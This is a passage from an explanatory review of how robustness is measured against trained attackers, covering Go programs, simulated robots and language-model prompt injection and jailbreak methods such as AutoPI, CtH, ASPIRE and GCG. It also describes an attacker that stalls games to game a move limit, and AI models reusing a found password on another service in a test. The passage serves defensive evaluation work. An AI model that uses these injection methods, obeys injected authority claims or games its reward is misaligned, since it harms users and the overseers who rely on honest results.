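Some of the trouble came from how the researchers trained the attacker. In the fourth round they moved it directly from an easier version of KataGo to the full version at 64 visits, where it won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. Starting at four visits and increasing the number gradually worked better, and they think doing so from the start could have saved 420 GPU-days.

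Partway through its training, the attacker that ended up using the two-stone trick learned to drag games out. Training games were scored if they reached a move limit, and the attacker could be ahead at that point even if it would have lost by playing on. At one stage, 59% of its games reached the limit. Counting those games as losses cut the share to 22%, and penalizing them more than ordinary losses cut it to zero. With a less careful team, the attacker might have kept stalling, and KataGo's later success against it would have been very weak evidence that KataGo was hard to beat.

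An attacker's learning curve is a poor guide to whether more training would help. Wang and colleagues' original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply. In the seventh round, Tseng and colleagues planned to stop after 200 million training steps, but the attacker began to improve faster at 190 million, so they let it continue. Another attacker, which started as a copy of KataGo, had made no progress after 50 million steps, by which point other attackers had clearly improved. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether it would have improved later. For the same reason, they do not conclude that the two attackers with 4% and 5% had reached their limit.

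### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

Defending against any one fixed attacker took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. At 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker, and it still beat the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks, and that the compute needed to find those attacks is the obstacle.

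The defences also increased the compute needed to train a successful attacker, at least when KataGo searched deeply. The original attacker won 97% of its games against the undefended version at 4,096 visits after 2,223 GPU-days of training. The attacker trained for 7,337 GPU-days won 59% against the ninth-round program. The advantage disappeared at low visit counts. One of the new attackers won over 60% of its games at 256 visits after only about 500 GPU-days, less training than the original attacker had needed to exploit the undefended program.

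Tseng and colleagues define a measure for this, called training-compute robustness. Suppose a system uses a fixed amount of computation for each move. Its robustness at level p is the smallest amount of training compute, over a stated set of training methods, that produces an attacker which:

1. beats the system in at least a share 1 − p of games, and
2. uses no more computation per move than the system does.

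Dividing the attacker's compute by the compute used to train the system gives the system's relative robustness. At 512 visits, the ninth-round program lost 81% of its games to an attacker that used just under 5% as much compute as the program's training, so its relative robustness at the 19% level is at most 5%. At 4,096 visits, it lost 59% of its games to an attacker that used 26% as much, so its relative robustness at the 41% level is at most 26%.

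Both figures are upper limits on the compute needed, because another method may train an equally good attacker with less. The 1,401 GPU-days used to train one attacker to reach 4% at 4,096 visits are not a lower limit on the compute an attack needs. To establish a lower limit, an evaluator would have to show that every method in the stated set fails with the same amount of compute.

The measure must also specify the attacker's access. An attacker who holds the system's weights can copy it and win half the games without any training, so robustness at the 50% level is zero. Tseng and colleagues therefore work mainly with attackers who can run the network on any position but cannot read its weights. Training an equally strong player from scratch takes no more compute than the system itself did, so robustness at that level is at most 100%. The undefended KataGo lowers that limit to 77%, because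 it had used 77% of the ninth-round program's compute and won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits. The defence had weakened the program's ordinary play slightly, enough that undefended KataGo, playing normally, beat it more often than the best attacker did.

The percentages partly depend on which compute is counted as part of the defence. The ninth-round program's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 spent training the ordinary version of KataGo it started from. The defence added about 6,600, including the compute for the attackers it trained against. The attacker that needed less than 5% as much compute as the total needed about 21% as much as the defence alone. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how far a defence shifts the balance between attacker and defender.

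### Thousands of attackers for one walking robot

Robot simulations take much less computing power than Go, so researchers can train many attackers. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each defended robot. They tested 776 combinations of settings across three methods, PA-AD, SA-RL and Robust SARSA (RS), and ran each combination with three random seeds. RS trains a network to estimate how much reward each of the robot's possible actions will eventually bring, then chooses false sensor readings that push the robot towards bad actions. Sun and colleagues count RS among the hand-designed attacks that can miss the strongest attacker even when they run perfectly.

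The table shows some of the results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot that earns reward by walking, when the attacker can shift the robot's readings by up to 0.05. Each attack column gives the robot's score under the most damaging attacker that the method produced. RS produced 432 attackers, SA-RL produced 600 and PA-AD produced 1,296.

| Defence | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
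| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 | 401 |
| WocaR | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 | 185 |

An evaluator who used only SA-RL would have ranked PA-ATLA far ahead of Advis, by 4,701 to 2,155. Using only RS would have put Advis ahead by 3,190 to 1,624, and using only PA-AD would have put PA-ATLA slightly ahead. All three methods search the same class of attackers, so each system's lowest score is the best available estimate of its worst case. By that measure, Advis leads by 2,155 to 1,624.

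The SA-RL result for PA-ATLA came from 600 trained attackers, far more than most evaluators would run. It still missed the worst case by at least 3,077 points.

The robots' scores vary a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of roughly 1,100 to 1,800 for these two defences. But each score summarises 1,000 episodes, so chance differences between them are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because Andam and colleagues trained each defence with only three random seeds.

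The scores are also interquartile means, which discard the best and worst quarters of episodes and average the rest. If an attacker made a robot fall over in a fifth of its episodes, those falls would not affect the score. So even the column of lowest scores might not show an attacker that causes occasional disasters.

RS did better than its theory would suggest. Andam and colleagues tested six defences on three kinds of robot, 18 cases in all. RS produced the most damaging attacker in ten cases and SA-RL in seven. PA-AD did so in only one, although it had the most attempts and is one of the two methods whose perfect solution is certain to be a strongest attacker. In this experiment, training usually produced a more damaging attacker when it used a cruder goal it could reach than when it used the correct goal and fell short.

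That order doesn't hold everywhere either. When Sun and colleagues attacked their own version of PA-ATLA on the walking task, with the same limit on changes to the readings, the robot still scored 3,966 points under RS, 3,450 under SA-RL and 2,248 under PA-AD. RS was therefore the weakest of the three attacks in this test, though it was the strongest in the later one. The two teams trained their robots with different code, so the comparison is loose, but it gives an evaluator little reason to trust a ranking of attack methods from an earlier paper.

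Sun and colleagues' results show that how strong a defence looks can depend on the attacks available when it is tested. A four-legged robot called Ant scored 2,511 and 3,765 points with two different defences under SA-RL, the strongest attack known at the time. Under PA-AD, with the same limit on sensor changes, it scored −1,296 and 220.

The best of PA-AD's 432 combinations of settings for one defence are rarely the best for another. An evaluator who tunes an attacker against one defence and reuses it on the others will therefore tend to overestimate the others.

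### Who chose the attacks?

Advis, Andam and colleagues' own method, reweights ordinary training episodes to estimate how the robot would score under attack, then trains the robot to keep that estimate high. In their main comparison, Advis's lowest score is better than any other method's on all three kinds of robot. On the walking robot, that result depends on including RS. Without RS, PA-ATLA's lowest score would be 3,737, while Advis's would stay at 2,155.

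Including RS was right, since it found real failures. But someone who preferred PA-ATLA could have published only the other two columns and called them a thorough test against learned attackers. The results for Advis also depend on which attackers were tried, because a fourth method might expose failures in Advis as RS did in PA-ATLA.

The researchers also used the same full set of attackers to choose each defence's settings and to produce its reported scores, so every defence had some chance to fit the test. Advis may have had more, because the researchers could also try three versions of its training goal, and the best version differed between robots. They gave all the defences the same network and number of training steps, and left out an extra SA-Reg term that earlier researchers had combined with several of the rival methods. This makes each method's contribution easier to see, but it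 may also have weakened some of the rivals.

WocaR's scores show why results from different papers should be compared with care. Liang and colleagues, who designed WocaR, reported that it scored 2,722 points under the PA-AD attack on a two-legged walking task, while another defence, PA-ATLA, scored 2,248. In a later test by Andam and colleagues, WocaR scored 284 under PA-AD and PA-ATLA scored 3,737. Andam's team used more attackers, but it also rewrote and retrained both defences, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from better attacks.

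### Averaging over the worst attackers

The lowest score depends on a single attacker, and the average over all attackers can hide a disaster. Andam and colleagues also report a compromise called conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average score over a chosen share of the most damaging attackers. With n attackers, put the scores in order from lowest to highest, R₁, R₂ and so on. If α is the share and k = αn, then:

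CVaR_α = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

When k is 1, this is the lowest score, and when α is 1, it is the ordinary average.

An invented example shows why the share matters. An evaluator trains 100 attackers against each of two robots. Against robot P, two attackers cut the score to 400 points and the other 98 leave it at 4,500. Against robot Q, five cut it to 2,200 and the other 95 leave it at 3,000.

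| Attackers in the average | Robot P | Robot Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 2% | 400 | 2,200 |
| Worst 5% | 2,860 | 2,200 |
| Worst 10% | 3,680 | 2,600 |
| All | 4,418 | 2,960 |

Q looks better if the evaluator averages the worst 2%, and P looks better for the three larger shares. Andam and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on the walking robot. Advis had the higher CVaR when they averaged the worst 2% of attackers (about 47 of 2,328) or fewer, and SA-Reg had the higher CVaR when they averaged more. They recommend averaging a small share when rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one when performance against a broad set of attacks also matters.

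A larger share suits an evaluator who wants to know how easily an attacker finds a serious weakness. Only two of the 100 attackers found the one in P, so an opponent with little time might well miss it. The lowest score is the relevant one when an opponent can train 100 attackers and keep the best.

CVaR also depends on which attackers the evaluator trained. If the evaluator adds 100 more attackers that each leave P with 4,500 points, the worst 5% contains ten attackers instead of five, and P's score rises from 2,860 to 3,680 even though P hasn't changed. The lowest score stays at 400. Adding attackers can lower the lowest score but never raise it, so it is safer than CVaR for comparing studies of different sizes.

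### How many attackers are enough?

Andam and colleagues used about 8,292 processor-hours for each kind of robot to test six defences, or about 36 minutes per attacker. This does not include training the defences or choosing their settings. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports the same processor time per defence.

Most earlier tests were much smaller. Andam and colleagues put the usual number of training runs used to look for the strongest attacker between 30 and 200. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) used about 70 against each robot, and gave every defence the same number. This is fair in one sense, but it doesn't make the search equally good for every defence.

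Whether 30 attackers are enough depends on how rare the damaging ones are. If an evaluator picks 30 combinations of settings at random, the chance of including at least one of the best 5% is about 79%, and with 70 it rises to 97%. The chance of including the single best of 432 combinations is only 7% with 30 and 16% with 70. For a robot like P, where two of the 100 attackers are damaging, an evaluator who ran 30 would have a 49% chance of missing both and reporting a lowest score of 4,500 instead of 400.

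Andam and colleagues checked whether a smaller random search could replace their full grid. They attacked PA-ATLA robots using the RS attack with 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly chosen combinations of settings. None of the searches found a stronger attacker than the grid had, but they came closer as the number of combinations rose. Random search is therefore a reasonable shortcut for a first look, and an evaluator can check whether the lowest score is still falling as they add attackers.

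A score that has stopped falling may still be far from the worst case. On the walking robot, none of SA-RL's 600 attackers brought PA-ATLA's score below 4,701 points, and more runs with similar settings would probably have ended near the same score. The grid also trained every SA-RL and PA-AD attacker for the same 2 million steps. In Go, some of the most damaging strategies appeared only after long periods with little progress, and a grid of short runs would have missed them however many settings it covered.

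## Does a varied set of attackers close the gap?

Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each defended robot, but they used three methods and varied only the settings and random seeds. Adding more attackers of the same kind mostly guards against an unlucky training run. A varied set is also meant to find weaknesses that attackers of one kind would keep missing. Researchers have built varied sets both to train systems and to test them, for different reasons in each case.

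### A robot that leans into the wind

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an attacker sends wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and does well until the wind stops or comes from the south. If the attacker picks a new direction at every moment, the gusts cancel out and the robot learns little. The robot needs to expect a strong, steady wind from an unknown side, which a single attacker of the usual kind cannot represent.

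Some invented numbers show the effect. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot falls.

| Gait | North wind | South wind | Each wind half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Lean south | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Crouch | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When the robot trains against the north wind alone, its best gait is leaning north, and crouching does worse. If the attacker then switches to the south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the two can keep switching in response to each other indefinitely. Crouching becomes the best gait only when the robot trains against both winds.

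A tester has an easier problem because the robot is frozen. If it leans north, one attacker blowing from the south exposes the fault completely. In theory, the right attacker is enough to test a frozen system, but testers use several because training may not produce that one.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained simulated robots against small populations of attackers. Each attacker could add a push to the robot's movements, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum action. Before every episode, the program picked one attacker at random. The robot learned from every episode, and each attacker learned only from its own. The reward didn't encourage the attackers to differ, so the researchers relied on different random starting weights and the randomness of training to make them differ. If the robot became too specialised against one attacker, another could gain by pushing in a different direction.

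### Attackers from other training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether a robot was robust by playing it against attackers from other training runs that differed only in their random seeds. A robot trained with one attacker scored well against that attacker but very badly against the attacker from any other run. Its training score, which researchers would normally report, did not reflect this weakness. Robots trained with three attackers scored well against the attackers from other runs too.

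Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues used a similar swap in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to measure how closely two learners adapt to each other. In a laser tag game on a small map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points on average, while pairs assembled from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map the loss was 72%. The loss was almost zero in an apple-collecting game, where the players had little need to respond to each other.

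A swap takes little extra work, since the attackers already exist, and it can reveal a weakness that the training score doesn't show. But Vinitsky and colleagues report the three-attacker results as an average over each run's attackers. Suppose that three attackers leave a robot with 3,000, 3,000 and 300 points. The average is a respectable 2,100, but the lowest score would have been more informative, because a real opponent could use the third attacker every time.

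The swapped attackers had also learned to beat other robots, so none had adapted to the robot it now faced. A harder test would be to freeze the finished robot and train a new attacker against it, as Gleave and colleagues did with their retrained runner.

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in the larger sets may simply have been weaker. To address this, they ran a test with no attacker. They changed the friction of different parts of the robot's body in eight ways that it had not been trained on, and averaged its scores.

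| Robot | No attacker in training | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

On Hopper, a robot trained with three attackers scored more than three times as high as one trained with none, and three quarters higher than one trained with a single attacker. On Ant, going from one attacker to three added only 66 points, or 2%, and training with five gave a slightly lower score than training with one. Training with no attacker but with random friction and body weight beat every attacker population on Hopper and Ant (1,636 and 3,613), though it did much worse than all of them on Half-Cheetah.

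These figures support the claim that the robots became sturdier in general. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because they are averages over eight conditions that were not chosen to be as harmful as possible. Many of those conditions were also ones the attackers could not produce.

On Hopper, the held-out score rose as the number of attackers increased to three, then roughly declined in tests of up to eleven. The total amount of training was fixed, so each attacker in a larger population got less practice. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that the score fell because the robot was learning to beat poorly trained opponents. They also say they have no convincing theory of why populations help. A population may approximate the mixture of attackers needed in the wind example, or it may just raise the chance that one member is strong. If it only raises that chance,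 an evaluator could get the same benefit by training one attacker several times and keeping the best.

### Policy-space response oracles

Game theory offers a more deliberate way to build a population. Lanctot and colleagues call their version policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns a good reply to a given opponent. For two players, it works as follows:

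1. Give each player one policy, which acts at random.
2. Play every policy of one player against every policy of the other, and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each of its policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the table, fill in the missing results and return to step 3.

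Each new attacker therefore has to beat a mixture that already does well against the old ones, which pushes it towards a new strategy. PSRO generalises an older method, double oracle, which in step 3 uses a Nash equilibrium of the table and in step 4 uses an exact best response chosen from every strategy in the full game.

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game. If neither player's best response improves on its current mixture, neither can gain by switching, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. If a best response does improve on the mixture, it cannot already be in the table, because the mixtures are an equilibrium among the strategies there. It is then added to the table, and since the game has a finite number of strategies, the process must end, though it may have to list every strategy first.

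In rock-paper-scissors, the table needs all three moves. If both players start with rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is for both to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each move with probability one third, and no reply can do better than break even on average.

If a learner that never discovers scissors replaces the exact best response, the process stops when both players always choose paper, because neither learner can find an improvement. This looks like an equilibrium, but scissors would win every game. PSRO also replaces exact best responses with learned ones, because exact ones are infeasible to compute in large games, so the guarantee no longer applies. Building a population therefore relies on the search premise in every round, because failing to find a better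 attacker proves nothing unless the search was good enough to find one.

Lanctot and colleagues tested policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in Leduc poker, where exploitability can be computed exactly. PSRO's exploitability fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A rival method, neural fictitious self-play, improved more slowly at first but ended up less exploitable. PSRO's population, which was trained to exploit known opponents, still did better than its rival against a fixed set of opponents, including random play.

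Some researchers add a reward for diversity to step 4. Several such rewards enlarge the "gamescape", roughly the range of results that mixtures of the population can produce. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) proves that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for getting closer to equilibrium. For example, it may not help if the population has only gained a player that loses in a new way. The paper instead proposes rewarding a larger range of strategies that the population can imitate by mixing, and links this measure to lower exploitability.

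Czempin and Gleave study population training as a defence against exploitation in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). Testing a trained system against members of its own training population, whatever that population is, can't establish how exploitable the system is, because it has already practised against them. Their scores reflect how well it learned, and finding what it still gets wrong requires an attacker trained afterwards.

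### Rewarding new kinds of attack

Robot attackers differ in how and when they push. It is much less clear when two attacks on a language model count as different, because messages with hardly any words in common can rely on the same trick, and messages that differ by only a phrase can work for different reasons.

One solution is to keep an archive of different kinds of attack. Rainbow Teaming and Ferret, two methods for finding requests that a model should refuse but doesn't, arrange the archive as a grid, with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. They search for an attack to fill every cell. Once a cell holds a good attack, finding a similar one adds little to the archive, so the search moves on to the empty cells.

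In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to personal assistants that keep instructions and memories in files between sessions. They observed that a language model left to invent attacks concentrates on a few familiar pairings of risk and strategy. Their program counts the attacks in each part of a grid of risks and strategies, and keeps a summary of recurring settings and phrases. It then prompts the generator to fill the gaps and avoid the repetition.

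Such a grid looks less complete the more finely researchers divide it. Li and colleagues use nine risks and twelve strategies, which makes 108 pairings. They also distinguish five kinds of file and two stages of attack, which makes 1,080 combinations. Their published benchmark has 330 cases, enough to cover every pairing, but at least 750 of the combinations have no case.

Trained attackers can game a reward for diversity, just as they can game one for success. Damianakis and Psounis report that when the reward depends on how much two texts differ in wording or in a numerical summary of their meaning, attackers raise it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant openings. They also report that Google, when testing its Gemini 4 models, rewards the attacker for finding new ways to manipulate them rather than for new wordings.

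### What a defender learns from narrow attacks

Developers use successful attacks as training data, so a repetitive attacker can leave a defence with gaps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They added attacks written by RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for success, to a set of standard prompt injections. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates. After the model trained on the combined set, the success rate of one family of unseen attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

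This result is less alarming because the training helped overall. The average success rate across the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. One family of attacks was no less dangerous after the training, but it is uncertain whether it became more dangerous. The team measured fixed attacks on 420 cases, and a five-point difference in a sample of that size could be chance.

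Besides the variety of the attacks, what the model learned from them also made a large difference on these tests. He, Wang and colleagues trained a version of the model to reason, before each action, about whether the action followed from the user's own request. Against this version, the unseen fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% without the reasoning, and the adaptive search succeeded 27.5% of the time.

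One attempt to measure the value of variety uses an archive without a fixed grid. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack in a sentence or two. A statistical method then finds a small set of basic strategies whose combinations reproduce those descriptions. The attacker earns an extra reward when combinations of the existing strategies are a poor match for its new attack, and successful attacks of this kind join the archive.

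The researchers ran the attacker for five phases with this reward and five without it. After each phase, they trained a new defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on an unfamiliar family of attacks. Without the reward, the attacker's attacks became more like those already known, and the unfamiliar family's success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, the attacker's attacks became less familiar, and the success rate fell from 50% to 20%. These changes fit the theory, but the evidence is weak because the run with the reward began with a much worse defender and the two runs ended only five points apart.

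Anthropic has reported a similar gap, according to Damianakis and Psounis. It found that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool output left early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in.

### Counting techniques

Damianakis and Psounis argue that a test should report which kinds of attack it tried as well as how often it succeeded. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best attacker restricted to one kind of attack, c. Let C be the set of all kinds and S the set that the evaluator tested. Then:

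lowest R(c) over S ≥ lowest R(c) over C

S is part of C, so the lowest value in C can't be higher than the lowest in S. If a system survives three kinds of attack in 90%, 80% and 30% of scenarios, a test limited to the first two will report a worst case of 80% instead of 30%. The restricted attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which beat the general one, has been cited as a sign of how large the difference can be.

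Two further assumptions make the reported figure too high. R(c) is defined by the best attacker of each kind, and the attacker in the test may be worse. A real opponent can also change techniques from one scenario to the next. Suppose that one technique breaks scenarios 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks scenarios 4 to 6. The system survives each technique in 70% of scenarios, but it survives an opponent who uses both in only 40%. Apart from sampling error, the whole chain runs in one direction:

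lowest measured survival over S ≥ lowest R(c) over S ≥ lowest R(c) over C ≥ survival against an opponent free to use all of C

Testing more techniques tightens the second step. The first still depends on how well the attacker searches within each technique.

Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI takes its list of techniques from a catalogue called PIAtlas, which sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Attacks in the six classes change, respectively, how an instruction is stated, where it seems to come from, how legible it is, the reasons given for obeying it, the situation around it, and the form of the reply. The benchmarks developers usually use to test their defences include between two and four of the six classes.

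The broad version of AutoPI first tries one fixed injection. Then, for each of 132 sub-techniques, it gives a language model the definition and an example and asks for one short line suited to the scenario. If a line fails, the same model diagnoses what went wrong, and AutoPI reworks the line three times. That makes 1 + 132 × 4, or 529 attempts. The narrow version skips the sub-techniques and keeps reworking the fixed injection.

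The table compares both versions with the trained attackers PIMiner and CtH, all targeting Qwen3.6-35B on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attackers had roughly equal computing budgets for the success rates, but PIMiner and CtH ran longer for the technique counts.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, narrow | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
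| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, broad | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

The broad version broke the fewest scenarios but found the most ways to break a scenario. CtH did nearly the opposite. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim to some form of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation to act. OpenAI's red-teaming model GPT-Red likewise converged on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

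CtH is clearly the better tool for an evaluator who wants a lower bound on how often this model can fail. Coverage matters more once the developer starts training against the attacks. Training the model to distrust claims of authority might make CtH's success rate collapse, but most of the other techniques could still work. After KataGo's developers trained it against the ring attack, a new attacker succeeded with an unrelated trick.

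### Is the measure circular?

AutoPI writes its attacks from the same catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis use to count them, so a high count might only reflect how the attacks were made. To guard against this, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text three times, without telling it which attacker wrote the text or which technique the text was supposed to use. They accepted a label if at least two of the three agreed. Of the successful texts from the sweep through the catalogue, 78% showed the technique the generator had been asked to use.

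They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, the broad version's lead shrank, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for CtH. The lead was wider when they left out the scenarios that the fixed injection breaks by itself, at 26.0 techniques against 20.8 for PIMiner.

Another check, made without the catalogue, used two language models to convert the texts into numbers and measured how far apart the attacks were in meaning. On the harder scenarios, the broad version's attacks were the most varied under both models. Over all scenarios, they tied with PIMiner's under one model and were less varied under the other. The claim that AutoPI's attacks are more varied is therefore fairly well supported on the harder scenarios but doubtful on the full set.

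On the smaller IPI Arena benchmark, the measures rank the attackers differently. With eight successes each, PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques, CtH 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. But a pair of AutoPI's successes shared fewer techniques, on average, than a pair of either rival's. AutoPI's texts also differed more in meaning than PIMiner's with both language models, though CtH came first with one of them. PIMiner's injections are long and combine about five techniques each, while AutoPI's usually contain one or two, so the count favours PIMiner when successes are few. This may not be unfair to AutoPI, because real injections often combine techniques, and a typical one in the researchers' collection uses three. AutoPI tried only one sub-technique at a time. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three, far too many to try on every scenario.

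A lack of recorded successes is also weak evidence that a technique does not work. Splitting an instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion never succeeded for the broad version, but all three succeeded for at least one rival. AutoPI stops at its first success in each scenario, so some techniques may have no recorded success because another technique worked first. On IPI Arena, the model that writes the injections produced no usable line in 24% of the sweep's attempts, because it declined some of the goals. An evaluator who sees no successes for a technique can't tell whether the system resisted it or the attacker never properly tried it.

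### More successes or more weaknesses?

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict between success and variety inside one attack system, *ASPIRE*. ASPIRE examines an AI agent's tools and the places where outside text can enter, such as emails and calendar entries. It maps the routes by which that text might lead to a harmful action, and updates the map after each test. One component, Explore, proposes tests of unconfirmed routes, and another, Exploit, repeats and extends tests that look promising.

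A weakness counts as distinct if its combination of harmful result, injection method and injection location is new. The figures below are for agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Components in use | Tests that succeeded | Distinct weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

An evaluator who compared the individual components by success rate would have chosen Exploit and missed most of what Explore found. The combination did best on both success rate and variety, so increasing variety need not lower the success rate.

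The 96 combinations counted as weaknesses may come from far fewer underlying faults, because the same trick in an email and in a calendar entry counts twice. ASPIRE also chooses its own goals and writes the innocent request that sets the agent to work, so its success rate is unlike a rate on a fixed benchmark. That makes it hard to interpret the comparison with rival attackers, which had to use fixed requests and succeeded less than 1% of the time.

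Still, the two measures can lead to different decisions. He, Mitra and colleagues tested three defences, and Damianakis and Psounis report how each affected the number of distinct weaknesses.

| Defence | Tests that succeeded | Reduction in distinct weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

PI-Guard had the lowest attack success rate, but MELON, which hardly changed that rate, removed the most weaknesses. None of the three defenses reduced the number of injection methods that worked. Small differences in these counts may be noise because each search takes a different path, but the table doesn't support the idea that a lower success rate leaves attackers fewer ways to succeed.

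### Blind spots that a larger set shares

Technique coverage depends on which techniques researchers have listed. AutoPI's broad version covered 31 of 34 techniques, or 91%. If researchers added six more to the list tomorrow and none of AutoPI's existing successes used them, coverage would fall to 78% with no change in the system or the attacks. Before Wang and colleagues' work, a list of known weaknesses in Go programs would not have included large rings of stones. An attacker could have reported full coverage of that list and still missed KataGo's most serious fault.

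Catalogues also leave out whole dimensions of attack. AutoPI varies how the text is built, while the benchmark fixes where the text appears and what the attacker wants. AutoPI does not try strings of characters found by numerical optimisation, or instructions hidden in images. These attacks lie outside the class it tests, so we can't infer anything about them from high coverage.

Adding more attackers does not close the gap when they are all built the same way. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 copies of one attack program against GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to the ones it has visited least and tries something new from there. The copies differed only in their random seeds. About 20 copies found four types of attack. Increasing the number to 100 raised the total of confirmed attacks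 to 54 but added no new types. The counts are small and vary a lot between seeds, so it is uncertain exactly how many copies it took before new types stopped appearing.

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, repeated an attack on a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times with each of four older language models. Qwen2.5-Coder took a password it had found in one service and tried it on another in 57% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never did. The models did not all keep the same amount of conversation history, so the difference may come from the set-up rather than the models. Either way, an evaluator who used only Claude or Gemini in that set-up would have seen no sign of this method in 100 runs.

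A simple model shows where repetition stops helping. Let q be the chance that a recipe cannot find a certain weakness at all, however often it runs. If the recipe can find it, let m be the chance that any one run misses it. The chance that all n runs miss is:

q + (1 − q) × mⁿ

If each run has a 50% chance of missing the weakness (m) and the runs share no blind spot, 20 runs will all miss it about once in a million times. If there is also a 10% chance (q) that every run from the same recipe is blind to the weakness, all 20 will miss it slightly more than 10% of the time, and another thousand runs would not lower that below 10%. Adding a second recipe with its own independent 10% chance of being blind would lower it to about 1%.

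Making attackers independent of one another is difficult. The 600 SA-RL attackers that failed to find PA-ATLA's weakness shared a training method, and a different method found it. But language-model attackers built by different teams learn from much of the same text and often borrow from the same published attacks. In Go, two attackers that looked independent both failed where a third succeeded.

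## What did stronger attackers find in language-model defences that had passed their own tests?

Developers of a language-model defence usually run the first tests themselves, and for years most of them used attacks that already existed when they designed the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 such defences with attackers adapted to each one. The attackers' success rate was above 90% against most of the defences, whereas most of the original tests had found a rate near zero.

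The defences address two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, and the model should usually refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads. The model has to ignore those instructions and still finish the user's task, so a defence that makes it refuse everything has failed.

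### What "tested against an attack" used to mean

Perez and colleagues set the basic pattern for automated attackers in 2022. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one language model writing attacks, the model under test answering them, and an automatic judge picking out the failures. The simplest version writes many attacks and keeps those that work. Others use the judge's verdicts to train the attacker.

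Zou and colleagues introduced GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) in 2023, which looks for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. At each step it uses the model's gradients to guess which substitutions would help, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The attacker needs access to the weights to compute the gradients. Nasr and colleagues say GCG usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token string.

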